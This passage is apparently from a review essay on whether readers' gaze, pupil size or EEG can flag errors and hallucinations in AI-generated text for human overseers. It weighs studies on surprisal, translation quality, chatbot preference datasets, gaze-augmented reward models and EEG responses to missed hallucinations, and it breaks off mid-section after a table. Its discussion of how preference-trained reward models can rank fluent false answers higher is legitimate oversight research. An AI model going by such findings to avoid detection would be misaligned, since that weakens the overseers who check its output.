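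The problem could instead be the models' probabilities. In *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) produced a language model whose surprisal accounts for both the disruption in ambiguous sentences and reading times on natural text. They had to fine-tune the model to do this, so the result shows that such probabilities can exist but doesn't show that readers use them. They also ask what evidence could disprove the theory that surprisal explains reading difficulty.

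Timkey and colleagues favour a simpler explanation that fits the E-Z Reader model, in which surprisal reflects the effort of reading when it goes smoothly, and people look back when they fail to fit a word into the sentence.

On this account, there is no obvious reason for the false year to affect how the reader's eyes move. The year is too predictable to slow them down. "The bridge opened in 1934" is also grammatical and makes sense, so a reader who doesn't know the date has no reason to look back. Readers would be expected to look back when an error spoils the meaning of a sentence or contradicts something they remember. Fluent models presumably make fewer such errors than plausible factual mistakes.

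Software can calculate surprisal from the text in moments, so an overseer would gain little from a recording of the reader that captured only surprisal's effect on forward reading. A recording of rereading is more promising because the models predict rereading so badly. NSF's *What human reading reveals about AI prediction capabilities*, an article from the American agency that helped fund the research, makes a related point about simulated users, the AI systems that developers use to test whether instructions are clear. If these systems don't get confused where people do, the tests will miss problems that human users would encounter.

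But using rereading as a sign of errors would also produce many false alarms. The ambiguous sentences in the experiment contained no errors, yet they roughly doubled how often people looked back. Such sentences are uncommon in natural text, but the researchers found similar effects with an everyday construction. When people read "the bus driver who the kids followed" instead of "the bus driver who followed the kids", they looked back about twice as often from "the" and two and a half times as often from "kids". Readers also look back in ordinary text, with about one in ten eye movements. Someone who makes 400 eye movements on a page will therefore look back about 40 times, and a single error might add one or two more.

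A rule based on rereading might therefore be a better test of clarity than of truth. An editor could use it to find sentences that need rewording, but an overseer looking for false claims would have to check many awkward sentences and would still miss the false year.

### AI prose has its own reading pace

A tool that looks for unusual reading needs a baseline of normal reading, and people may read AI text differently even when nothing is wrong with it. Two recent comparisons of human and AI writing seem at first to disagree about how the reading differs.

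Researchers at the Technical University of Denmark and the Royal Danish Academy asked Microsoft's Copilot to imitate Hans Christian Andersen, Karen Blixen and Søren Kierkegaard. They then tracked the eyes of 13 people as they read the imitations and passages by the real writers. *Do not assume that text generated by artificial intelligence is interchangeable* (Brown, 2025) gives the number of readers as 12. Readers' fixations were shorter and more frequent on the AI text, which the researchers consider closer to skimming.

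Copilot's versions also had shorter sentences and fewer long words than the originals, so the wording alone might explain the faster fixations. But Brown reports that readers' pupils were slightly larger when they read the imitations of Andersen and Blixen, which usually indicates more effort or interest. With so few readers and only one AI system, the experiment can show that reading patterns may differ, but not how they differ in general.

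Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, made a much larger comparison without any new readers. They trained a model, RoBERTa-RT, on existing eye-tracking recordings to predict how long people will spend on each word. They also told GPT-5.6 Terra to rewrite 496 news articles without dropping or adding facts. They then used RoBERTa-RT to predict reading times for the originals and the rewrites.

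| Average per article | Human original | AI rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 511 words | 496 words |
| Predicted time per word | 229.9 ms | 233.4 ms |
| Predicted total time | 117.1 s | 115.6 s |
| Letters per word | 4.95 | 5.25 |

The rewrites were slightly quicker to read overall because they were shorter, but each word took a little longer. GPT used longer, rarer words than the originals and repeated itself less. Its words were also more predictable, with surprisal about 6.5% lower, which should have made them quicker to read, but their length and rarity appear to have outweighed that.

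These are predictions, and the differences are small. RoBERTa-RT's average error for a single text was 15 to 16 ms per word, more than four times the difference between the originals and the rewrites. Random errors largely cancel out over 496 pairs, but a consistent bias would not. The model was trained on newspaper articles, an Agatha Christie novel and short encyclopaedic texts. If GPT's prose affects reading speed in ways that the model couldn't learn from such texts, the predictions for the rewrites could all be too high or all be too low.

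The two comparisons may not conflict, partly because they measure different things. The Danish researchers measured the length of single fixations, whereas RoBERTa-RT predicts the total time on a word, which may include several fixations. For example, if people make one 230 ms fixation per word on a human text and an average of 1.2 fixations of 195 ms each on an AI text, their fixations are shorter on the AI text, but they spend slightly longer on each word (234 ms). The AI systems also had different tasks. Copilot simplified literary prose, while GPT replaced plain newspaper wording with longer words. People may not read all AI text the same way, because the writing varies with the model and the instructions.

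This variation could easily be larger than the effect of an error. Suppose a tool is calibrated to an overseer's normal pace on human-written news and then used to flag slow sentences in AI rewrites. If Cekini and colleagues' figures are right, a correct 20-word sentence would take about 70 ms longer than the baseline because of GPT's style, while the false year in the earlier example would add only 2 to 5 ms. The tool would therefore flag correct sentences for their style and miss the false year.

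The overseer's pace on human writing is therefore a poor baseline. A better one would be their pace on accurate text from the same AI system, preferably of the same type, adjusted for the length, frequency and surprisal of each word. The tool would then measure only how far the actual reading time differs from the expected time. If the expected time on "1932" is 240 ms and the overseer spends 400 ms, the extra 160 ms might indicate an error, but interest or a lapse of attention could also explain it.

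*EMTeC* is a good starting point for such a baseline. It contains the eye movements of 107 native English speakers reading texts in six categories, including news, summaries, fiction and poetry. Three language models generated the texts using five decoding strategies, which are methods of choosing the next word from the model's probabilities. The corpus includes the models' scores for the words they generated, so researchers can compare how long people spent on a word with how likely it was under the model that generated it. They could also test whether RoBERTa-RT's predictions hold for machine-generated text.

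The readers in *EMTeC* also rated how difficult and how engaging they found each text, which could help separate those influences from others. But newer models write differently, so the baseline would need updating, and an overseer's own pace may be far from the average. The annotations *EMTeC* describes are linguistic, such as grammar and readability. To learn whether false statements affect the remaining reading time, someone would first have to check which claims in the texts are true.

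## Eye movements as a measure of quality in machine translations and chatbot answers

Machine translation produced plenty of faulty text long before chatbots did, and some researchers tested whether readers' eye movements could measure its quality. Others have since run similar experiments on chatbot answers. Most of these studies compare gaze with people's opinions of a text, so a positive result shows that gaze reflects what people like or find easy to read. Whether gaze also reflects errors depends on how closely those opinions match the text's accuracy.

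### Gaze on bad translations

In one of the earliest experiments, *Eye Tracking as an Automatic MT Evaluation Technique* (Doherty, O'Brien and Carl, 2010), 10 native French speakers read 50 sentences from a virus checker's documentation, one at a time, for comprehension. A rule-based system had translated the sentences from English. Four people had already rated the system's output, and the researchers picked 25 of the best sentences and 25 of the worst. The participants didn't know about the ratings.

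The ten readers looked at the poor sentences for an average of 7.4 seconds and at the good ones for 5.1 seconds. The extra time came from more fixations, since the average length of a fixation was about the same for both. The differences in viewing time and number of fixations remained when the researchers allowed for sentence length. Only four of the readers had larger pupils on the poor sentences.

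These results allow a rough test of whether gaze can warn of errors. Twenty-three sentences had an above-average gaze time per character, and 15 of them were poor. A rule that flagged all 23 would have caught 60% of the poor sentences and wrongly flagged 32% of the good ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.72. That is modest, given that the researchers averaged gaze times over ten readers and left out every sentence of middling quality, two advantages an overseer would not have.

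The readers also never saw the English originals, so the experiment tested only how well the French read, not whether it was accurate.

Stymne, Danielsson and colleagues (2012), in *Eye Tracking as a Tool for Machine Translation Error Analysis*, looked at individual errors within texts. They asked 33 students to read four short European Parliament texts in Swedish, three translated by different machine translation systems and one by a human. Two of the researchers had marked the errors in the machine translations and drawn a box around each, usually covering a word or two. They drew other boxes around correct words for comparison. Twenty-two of the students produced complete gaze data.

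On average, these students looked at errors for 1,418 ms, with 3.3 fixations, and at correct words for 998 ms, with 2.5 fixations. They spent longest on words in the wrong order, then on incorrect and missing words. They spent the least time on English words that the system had failed to translate, probably because they all knew English.

The direction of the difference is plausible, but the exact figures are doubtful. The researchers didn't adjust for the size of the boxes, so the errors may have received more gaze partly because their boxes held more text. They report averages of 298 to 415 ms per error for the three systems separately, which don't fit an overall average of 1,418 ms. They also call the difference in fixations significant, although the reported test statistic (F = 0.58) is far too small for that.

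Total gaze time over whole texts did not differ significantly between the four translations, even though a human had written one of them. If an error adds 420 ms, 20 errors add only about 8 seconds to a text that takes two minutes or more to read, and people's reading speeds vary by much more than that. The total time an overseer spends on a document would therefore be a poor guide to how many errors it contains, even when each error slows them down.

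Asking the students was at least as informative. On an eight-point scale for the number of errors, they rated the human translation clearly better, with an average of 2.9 against 5.3 to 6.1 for the machine translations, though Stymne and colleagues report that the questionnaire differences were not significant either. Neither they nor Doherty and colleagues separated the errors readers noticed from those they missed, so the longer gaze may come entirely from the noticed ones.

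### Adding gaze to an automatic score

Gaze could still be useful if it improved on methods that need no reader. The best-known automatic score for translations is BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a reference translation. A good translation can score poorly because it is worded differently. Doherty and colleagues describe a French sentence that all the evaluators rated as good but that scored zero because its word order differed from the reference.

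In *Eyes Don't Lie*, Sajjad, Guzmán and colleagues (2016) tested whether gaze could make up for such weaknesses. They chose 60 sentences from a Spanish–English translation evaluation, each with one of its best and one of its worst translations. Six evaluators compared every translation with a reference and scored it from 0 to 100 while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. The researchers then used the recordings to predict which translation in each pair the evaluator had scored higher.

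They measured success with Kendall's tau, which here is the share of pairs that a method puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. Guessing gives a tau of about 0, and perfect prediction gives 1.

| Method | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Backward jumps of the eye within the translation | 0.22 | 61% |
| Time spent on the translation | 0.22 | 61% |
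| BLEU | 0.34 | 67% |
| BLEU and backward jumps | 0.38 | 69% |
| BLEU and the words in the order the evaluator looked at them | 0.42 | 71% |
| Average agreement between two evaluators | 0.33 | 67% |

The most successful combination used a language model to calculate how probable the words were in the order the evaluator had looked at them. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the language model, which could have estimated the translation's fluency without any gaze data. But backward jumps also improved on BLEU, so the eye movements themselves seem to have helped.

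Sajjad and colleagues note that their best method did better than the average agreement between evaluators. This comparison favours gaze, because the method predicts the score given by the person whose eye movements it uses, whereas agreement between evaluators compares scores from different people. Each evaluator also scored the translation directly, so the method would help an overseer only if it predicted an independent judgement of the translation better than that evaluator's score does. The experiment didn't test this.

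The errors in these translations were also easier to see than most errors in current AI text. Sajjad and colleagues mention untranslated words, wrong word order and wrong grammatical forms. In the translations that Stymne and colleagues analysed, the most common problem by far was incorrect words, which included agreement errors and superfluous words. A reader can notice errors like these without seeing the original, because the sentence itself is faulty.

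Current language models seldom produce such broken sentences. Their mistranslations are more likely to be smooth sentences with a missing "not" or a wrong figure, which may barely slow the reader. The translation experiments therefore show that clumsy text can affect gaze, but they are weak evidence that fluent mistakes would too.

### Chatbot answers and the readers' preferences

*Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces the GREAT dataset, which contains gaze recordings for more fluent text, though its chatbots are now several generations old. The researchers recruited 38 students at an English-language university programme, none of them native speakers. The texts were 39 answers from chatbots such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B, averaging 65 words. The researchers left out mathematics and code to reduce the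 influence of specialist knowledge.

Each student read 15 pairs of answers, one answer at a time, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. After each pair, they saw both answers together and rated their preference on a five-point scale, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other.

The answers came from MT-Bench, a dataset that already contained other people's preferences. He and colleagues first tried to predict these existing ratings rather than the students' own. They used three gaze measures and the negative log-likelihood of the text, which is the total surprisal of its words. The table shows how each measure related to the ratings and how much of their variance (R²) it explained.

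| Measure | Relation to the rating | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | Less probable texts had higher ratings | 0.062 |
| Gaze time per pixel | Longer times went with higher ratings | 0.064 |
| Number of backward eye movements | More movements went with higher ratings | 0.033 |
| Total fixation time | Longer times went with lower ratings | 0.013 |
| The three gaze measures together | | 0.099 |
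| All four measures | | 0.119 |

Adding gaze to text probability nearly doubled the explained variance in ratings, but 88% of the variance remained unexplained. The improvement was smaller on data held back for testing, where the correlation between predicted and actual ratings rose from 0.308 with text probability alone to 0.337 with gaze added.

He and colleagues also trained a small neural network to predict the students' preferences. From the text alone, it picked the preferred answer in 60.1% of the pairs where a student had a strong preference. Adding gaze time per pixel and total fixation time raised this to 63.9%. Strong preferences made up about 30% of the 487 usable pairs, or roughly 146, so the gain was five or six correct predictions. The researchers tried four combinations of gaze measures, and the best one only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046). When they trained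 the network on weak preferences and ties as well, gaze data raised its overall accuracy from 50.5% to at most 51.7%.

The students' stated preferences predicted other people's preferences much better than their gaze did, and collecting them took only a keypress. After the researchers converted the two rating scales to a common one, these stated preferences matched the MT-Bench ratings 80% of the time.

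### Does a long look mean a good answer or a bad one?

Using gaze to warn readers requires knowing which reading patterns indicate trouble, and GREAT reports conflicting results. Students spent more time per pixel on texts with higher ratings, but their total fixation time was longer on texts with lower ratings. This is strange because, when two people read the same text, the one who spends more time per pixel normally also has the longer total fixation time.

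A preference for short answers could explain both results, but not the whole pattern. Suppose a student spends 15 seconds on a 40-word answer and 25 seconds on an 80-word answer. The short answer has the longer time per word, and so per pixel, but the shorter total time. If people preferred short answers, the better-rated texts would therefore have more time per pixel and less total time. But the negative log-likelihood is a sum over all the words, so it tends to be higher for long texts, and it was positively related to the ratings. Counts of backward eye movements also tend to grow with length, and they were higher for the better-rated texts too. Some of these relationships may be peculiar to the 39 texts.

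He and colleagues' first hypothesis is that less time per pixel, meaning faster reading, predicts a higher rating. They found the opposite, but write that the result supports the hypothesis because longer looking reflects deeper engagement. They then explain the negative result for total fixation time by saying that people prefer texts that are easier to process. Each explanation is plausible on its own, but if a long look can mean either engagement or difficulty, an overseer can't tell from the recording whether to trust the text more or less.

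The students made an average of 109 eye movements per text, of which 48 (44%) went backwards, compared with about 10% in skilled reading. Reading in a second language probably accounts for some of the difference, but the tracker recorded gaze only 60 times a second, and the method may have counted tracking noise or the jump to a new line as looking back.

Two features of the analysis limit what it can show about an overseer. The researchers discarded readings whose duration was more than two standard deviations from the average. This is a reasonable way to remove faulty recordings, but it would also remove readings in which someone stopped for a long time over something odd. Their statistical models also account for differences between readers and between chatbots, but not between individual texts. Many students read the same text, and its probability was the same for all of them, so their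 readings are not independent evidence about what makes a text good. The reported p-values therefore probably understate the uncertainty.

Another dataset, OASST-ETC, suggests the opposite about reading time. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 24 people as they read pairs of answers to the same prompt and chose the better one. The researchers divided 360 prompts into eight sets and assigned each set to three people. They then compared reading times on the preferred and rejected answers, using the preferences from the original dataset.

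Readers spent slightly more time per word on the rejected answers. The average effect was 0.20 standard deviations, or 0.26 for answers on which the three readers had agreed. If the differences are normally distributed, an effect of 0.20 means that the rejected answer took longer to read per word in about 58% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

In GREAT, people looked longer at the better answers relative to their length, while in OASST-ETC they looked longer at the worse ones. The measures and the texts differ, so one result doesn't refute the other. But a tool calibrated on the first dataset could flag the better answers in the second as worse.

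Length may also affect the results in OASST-ETC, because the preferred answers were much longer than the rejected ones. People may spend less time per word on long answers, whatever their quality. A word count would then provide much of the same information as the time per word.

OASST-ETC may also not show how people read chatbot answers. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues call the answers LLM-generated, but they also describe the source, OASST1, as a human-generated dataset. Volunteers wrote the assistant's replies in OASST1. The researchers reproduce an answer that misspells "United States" and "Wikipedia", which a chatbot would be unlikely to do.

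The participants could also skip up to 15 of their 45 prompts if they felt unqualified to judge the answers. This probably made their preferences more reliable, but it removed many of the cases that matter most for oversight, where someone approves a false answer because they don't know the subject.

### Predicted gaze in a reward model

Developers are unlikely to track the eyes of everyone who rates chatbot answers. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) proposes predicting raters' gaze instead. Its system, GazeReward, adds these predictions to a reward model, which learns to score answers as people would. Developers use such scores to train chatbots to give answers that people prefer.

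A reward model learns from pairs in which people preferred one answer. If it gives the two answers scores of r₁ and r₂, the probability it assigns to people preferring the first is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the model's scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

GazeReward first passes the text through a separate model that predicts how long people would look at each word. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues tested two such models, both trained on recordings of people reading ordinary text. Additional layers convert the predictions into the same numerical form as the words, and the reward model receives both. The researchers built reward models from three language models and trained them on two sets of preferences, OASST1 and HelpSteer2. The table shows how often each reward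 model gave the preferred answer the higher score.

| Language model | OASST1, text only | OASST1, best with gaze | HelpSteer2, text only | HelpSteer2, best with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9% | 70.2% | 54.7% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.5% | 71.5% | 53.3% | 62.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.3% | 71.0% | 54.1% | 58.7% |

The gains range from about 4 to 9 percentage points. The researchers report them as relative increases, such as 17% for the rise from 53.3% to 62.4%. On a third set of preferences, RewardBench, they report a 46.9% increase for Mistral, but its accuracy with text alone was 41.2%, which is worse than guessing, and adding gaze raised it to 60.5%.

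Every version with predicted gaze beat the text-only model on the first two datasets, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Why the predictions helped is less clear. The gaze model calculates them from the same text the reward model already has, so they can't contain anything a real reader noticed. They might emphasize useful properties of the words, such as length and rarity. The extra layers could also have made the model easier to train. Feeding meaningless numbers through the same layers would help separate these explanations.

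Predicted gaze may also be a poor substitute for real gaze. When Lopez-Cardona and colleagues applied one of the two prediction models to the answers in OASST-ETC, the differences between preferred and rejected answers were mostly smaller than in the real recordings. None of these differences was statistically significant for the answers on which the readers agreed. The researchers suggest that training the model on gaze recorded during this kind of task would improve it.

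Even a perfect prediction of how the average person reads a text would not help an overseer much. If ordinary readers don't slow down at a false date, an accurate gaze model trained on them won't predict a slowdown there, even if an expert would stop.

### A preferred answer can be false

Predicting preference and detecting errors are different tasks. Suppose a bridge opened in 1932, and someone asks two chatbots when it opened and why the town built it. One answers that it opened in 1934 after a long local campaign and gave farmers on the north bank a reliable route to market. The other writes, "1932. It replaced the ferry." Everything in both answers is true except the year 1934.

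Someone who doesn't know the date will probably prefer the first answer, which is more informative and pleasant to read. A reward model trained on that choice would learn to score the false answer higher. If gaze data helped the model predict the choice, the data would make the model more confident in the wrong answer.

A method can predict every preference correctly and still be useless for finding errors. Suppose readers who don't know the facts compare 100 pairs like this one, each with one false answer, and prefer the false answer in 50. A perfect predictor of their preferences will rank the false answer below the true one in only the other 50 pairs, which is no better than chance. If readers prefer the false answer in 60 pairs, perhaps because false answers tend to be more detailed, the predictor will do worse than chance.

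Preferences contain some information about accuracy, because people who recognise an error will usually prefer the other answer. They may also look at the error for longer, but an overseer who has already recognised it doesn't need a warning based on gaze.

A reader's preference between two answers also doesn't show whether either is true. The reader can prefer the better of two false answers, or reject a true one because the other is clearer. An overseer often has to decide whether to accept a single answer, and for that they need to know whether its claims are true, not whether people would rank it above an alternative.

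HelpSteer2 would allow a more direct test, because people rated its answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used only the helpfulness ratings to decide which answer counted as preferred. Researchers could record people's gaze as they read pairs in which the more helpful answer is the less correct one. If gaze followed the helpfulness ratings in those pairs, it would measure how much people liked an answer. If it followed the correctness ratings, even when readers chose the less correct answer, an overseer could learn something about correctness from gaze that the readers' choices didn't show.

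## Gaze and brain recordings of readers who check AI output for hallucinations

People choosing between two answers have less reason to check every claim than an overseer does, so experiments in which people look for hallucinations are closer to an overseer's work. These experiments can also show whether readers who are looking for errors still react to the ones they miss.

### How readers check a claim against its source

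In *Eyes Show the Way* (2023), Maharaj, Saxena and colleagues built what they describe as the first eye-tracking corpus for hallucination detection. At the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, five people aged 21 to 25 read 500 pairs of texts. Each pair had a claim of about 13 words and a source passage of about 92 words. The readers pressed one key if the claim was faithful to the passage and another if it wasn't.

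The readers' agreement had a kappa of 0.60, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If they judged about half of the claims to be hallucinated, two readers would have disagreed on about one claim in five.

The readers first memorised the claim, or at least its names and numbers. They then scanned the passage from the beginning for a sentence that resembled it, and read that sentence closely. On average, 78% of their fixation on the passage fell on one or two sentences, and they never fixated on most of its words. The instructions told them to treat the task as search and matching, which probably strengthened this pattern.

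In this task, a long look at a sentence shows that the reader thinks it is relevant to the claim, whether it confirms the claim or contradicts it. An overseer's manager could therefore use a recording to see which evidence the overseer consulted, but not whether that evidence supported the claim.

Maharaj and colleagues expected readers to look longer at the words that make a claim false, and they show one example where this happened. But they don't compare fixation on true and false claims, or on caught and missed errors, so their analysis can't show whether hallucinations attracted more gaze. The corpus contains the readers' answers and eye movements, so other researchers could make both comparisons.

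Some missed errors would be available for such an analysis. For example, one reader accepted a claim about the "Marriage Protection Act" when the passage referred to the "Defense of Marriage Act". The substitution resembles the Moses illusion, and Bohan found no reliable trace of such missed anomalies in ordinary reading.

The errors were also simpler than many real hallucinations. The claims came from FactCC, a dataset of sentences taken from the passages and altered by rule, for example by swapping a name or adding a negation. The evidence against a false claim was usually in a single sentence with nearly the same wording. A chatbot can also invent a detail that isn't in the source. To catch that, a reader has to search the whole source, which may produce a very different gaze pattern.

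### What gaze added to a hallucination detector

The researchers used the recordings to help build an automatic detector that works in three steps. It first selects the sentence in the passage that best matches the claim, by a majority vote of five language models that each choose the sentence they rate as most similar. The researchers chose this method partly because, in 96.1% of the pairs, it picked the sentence that readers had looked at longest. The best single model did so in 95.9%, a difference of about one pair in 500.

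The detector then gives a weight to each word in the claim and the selected sentence. The researchers first train the part that assigns these weights to predict how long people look at each word, using eye-tracking data from the new corpus and two corpora of ordinary reading, PROVO and GECO. They then train it further, together with the rest of the detector, on claims labelled as hallucinated or faithful.

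In the last step, the language model BERT represents each word as a list of numbers. The detector multiplies these numbers by the word's weight and feeds the results to a classifier, which calculates

Y = sigmoid(W · (F ∘ E) + b)

Here E contains the word representations, F contains the weights, and ∘ multiplies each representation by its own weight. The classifier learns W and b in training, and the sigmoid function turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. A high weight on a word such as "not" makes it count for more in the verdict.

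Maharaj and colleagues scored their detector by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of hallucinated claims it catches and the share of faithful claims it accepts. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| BERT with sentence selection | 0.695 |
| BERT with sentence selection and word weights | 0.864 |
| The same, trained on the full gaze data | 0.871 |
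| SummaC-Conv, which uses only text | 0.895 |

Most of the improvement came from adding the word weights, which the detector can also learn from labelled claims. Training on the full gaze data added 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The test set contained only 62 hallucinated claims, so catching one more would have raised balanced accuracy by 0.8 points.

SummaC-Conv did better without any gaze data. The researchers point out that their detector was right about 92% of the claims that SummaC-Conv got wrong. This comparison leaves out the claims that SummaC-Conv got right and their detector got wrong.

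Like GazeReward, the detector uses only the text when it checks a new claim, so its results can't reflect anything a live reader noticed.

Gaze data may be more useful for preventing hallucinations. *Gaze-VLM* (2025) describes a way to train a vision-language model, an AI system that interprets images as well as text, to attend to where people look. An evaluator who didn't know which model had produced each output found hallucinations in 28 of 200 outputs from the gaze-trained model, which the researchers report as a significant reduction. Fewer errors would help an overseer, but this method doesn't show where the remaining errors are.

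### Brain responses to hallucinations that people miss

A reader might register an error without moving their eyes any differently. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, could in principle detect such a reaction. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (Zhu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used EEG to record 27 people as they checked descriptions of images.

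The researchers took 60 descriptions by a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, and chose one hallucinated and one accurate sentence from each. Participants looked at an image for six seconds and then read a sentence about it, one word every 750 ms. After the last word, they said whether the sentence matched the image.

They answered 84% of the 120 questions correctly. Their detection rate ranged from 86% for hallucinated attributes, such as a wrong number of objects, to 91% for hallucinated relations between objects. These figures imply that each person missed about seven of the 60 hallucinations and wrongly objected to about one in five accurate sentences.

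Zhu and colleagues averaged the EEG signal after each type of word to obtain event-related potentials, the brain's typical electrical responses to an event. They compared four components of these responses in seven scalp regions. "Larger" in the table means the difference was statistically significant in at least one region after correction for the number of regions compared.

| Component | Time after the word appeared | Usual interpretation | Caught errors compared with sound words | Caught errors compared with missed errors | Missed errors compared with sound words |
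|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N100 | 50–120 ms | Early attention | Larger | Larger | No significant difference |
| P200 | 120–280 ms | Attention to something that stands out | Larger | Larger | No significant difference |
| N400 | 280–550 ms | Effort to fit a word's meaning into its context | Larger | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| P600 | 550–750 ms | Reanalysis after a conflict | Larger | Larger | No significant difference |

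Participants' brain responses to hallucinations they caught differed from their responses to non-hallucinated words at every stage, but their responses to hallucinations they missed did not differ significantly at any stage. The researchers conclude that the missed hallucinations did not trigger the usual fact-checking process.

As a possible exception, they suggest that people may subconsciously register a conflict in meaning even when they give the wrong answer, because the N400 did not differ significantly between caught and missed hallucinations. The rest of their data give this idea little support. Before the correction, the N400 differed between caught and missed hallucinations in five of the seven regions, but did not differ between missed hallucinations and sound words in any region. The response to missed hallucinations therefore looks more like the response to sound words.

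Readers might still respond weakly to hallucinations they miss. Zhu and colleagues calculate that their experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.46 standard deviations, so it could easily have failed to detect a much smaller one. Each person missed only about seven hallucinations, so their average response to them was also noisy.

The researchers then trained classifiers to detect hallucinations from the EEG data. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen hallucination higher than a randomly chosen sound item. Guessing gives 0.5. For hallucinations that readers caught, the best classifier for single words reached 0.94 when trained on data from the same person and 0.86 when tested on someone new. For hallucinations that readers missed, AUCs for words and whole sentences ranged from 0.49 to 0.57, and none was significantly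 better than guessing.

A classifier could have achieved the high scores for caught hallucinations by detecting participants' decisions, since they had rejected all the sentences with caught hallucinations and accepted all the sound sentences in the comparison. Their keypresses already recorded those decisions, so the high scores don't show that the EEG added any information. Participants had accepted both the sentences with missed hallucinations and the sound sentences compared with them, so success in telling these apart would have shown that the EEG contained information their answers didn't.

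But the classifiers' failure to distinguish missed hallucinations from accurate words is only weak evidence that the brain responds to both in the same way. The classifiers also failed to distinguish missed hallucinations from caught ones, with scores between 0.46 and 0.55. If the brain does respond to missed hallucinations as it does to accurate words, this should have been about as easy as distinguishing accurate words from caught hallucinations. The classifiers probably had too few missed hallucinations to learn from.

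Zhu and colleagues also report that EEG responses averaged across all 27 participants detected hallucinations better than four automatic methods, with an AUC of 0.93 against 0.85 to 0.89. An organisation that could have 27 people check every sentence would probably do at least as well by counting their votes instead of recording EEG.

For an overseer, the most important result is that readers showed no clear response to errors they missed. An error's meaning can affect gaze only through the brain, so if the brain doesn't react, a more precise eye tracker won't help. The researchers suggest that an interface could decode EEG as people read and warn them about hallucinations, but on their evidence it would mostly warn people about errors they had already caught.

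The experiment doesn't rule out a useful gaze signal. Participants saw one word at a time, so they couldn't look back, which was one of the few signs of missed errors in the Lund experiments on ill-fitting antonyms. A reader's reaction may also depend on why they missed the error. A participant who never noticed how many chairs were in the image had no reason to react to the wrong number, but someone who knows the right answer and overlooks the error might react slightly. Researchers would have to test what participants remembered about each image to separate the two cases.

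### True and false headlines

Researchers have also compared how people read true and false news, usually without AI-generated text. Their results conflict on whether people look longer at true or false headlines.

In *Factuality Checking in News Headlines with Eye Tracking* (Hansen, Hansen and colleagues, 2020), 55 people read 108 headlines, three at a time. Two headlines on each screen were true. The researchers had made the third false by reversing part of a real one, for example by changing "most expensive" to "least expensive". They asked participants which of the three was the most recent and didn't tell them that any were false.

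Participants spent less time looking at false headlines than at true ones because they made fewer fixations on them. The average length of a fixation did not differ significantly. The effect was small, with total fixation time 0.11 standard deviations lower for false headlines. Placing a headline at the bottom of the screen instead of the top reduced it by 0.24 standard deviations.

The task might explain the difference. People judge how recent a headline is by trying to remember the event. A true headline may remind them of news they have seen, which gives them something to think about, while a false one may not. An overseer checking facts might instead spend longer on a claim they don't recognise.

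Hansen and colleagues then used gaze, along with each headline's length and position, to predict which headlines were false. They combined the recordings of 28 people and tested the method on headlines it hadn't been trained on. It caught 66% of the false headlines and wrongly flagged 38% of the true ones, a d′ of about 0.72. The gaze-time rule from Doherty and colleagues' machine translation experiment had the same d′ after averaging over ten readers.

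The method had an AUC of 0.69, and its performance dropped rapidly with 15 or fewer people. A single reader's gaze would be much less informative. Participants' total gaze time per headline differed by 0.15 standard deviations between true and false headlines. If these times are normally distributed, one person's gaze time would identify the false headline in a true–false pair about 54% of the time. The researchers didn't ask participants which headlines they thought were false, so it is unclear whether gaze would have added anything to a simple vote.

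*Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) describes the opposite pattern, summarising earlier work as finding longer fixations and larger pupils when people read fake news. Shi, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2023) give a similar summary in *True or false?* and cite Hansen and colleagues in support. However, Hansen and colleagues' experiment found that people looked less at false headlines, and it didn't report pupil size.

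The experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that a claim's falsity may not be what determines how much mental effort readers spend on it. Forty people examined claims about COVID-19 in a mock fact-checking system, which showed five news headlines under each claim. The researchers estimated this effort from pupil size and analysed the claims that were clearly true or clearly false.

For true claims, the headlines required more effort when they gave incorrect evidence and contradicted the participant's prior beliefs. For false claims, they required more effort when they gave correct evidence and agreed with those beliefs. In both cases, the headlines that required more effort denied the claim. Participants may have worked harder because the headline disagreed with the claim above it, whichever was right. If so, an overseer's pupils might widen when a chatbot correctly denies a popular myth.

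Recordings can sometimes contain information that readers can't report. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* describes an experiment in which readers could barely tell AI-written news articles from human-written ones, but a model trained on their gaze and physiological data could predict the source. However, the model did not predict whether the articles were true, and it may have relied on how AI writing style affects reading.

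### Time spent on right and wrong chatbot answers

Time on task is much easier to collect than gaze. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) recorded the time that 308 people took to answer eight difficult questions each with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's responses in advance. Half of the responses gave the wrong answer, and the full set varied in whether they included an explanation and links to sources.

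| Theta's response | Average time when Theta was right | Average time when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 63 s | 53 s |
| Answer and explanation | 65 s | 63 s |
| Answer and sources | 74 s | 83 s |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 78 s | 86 s |

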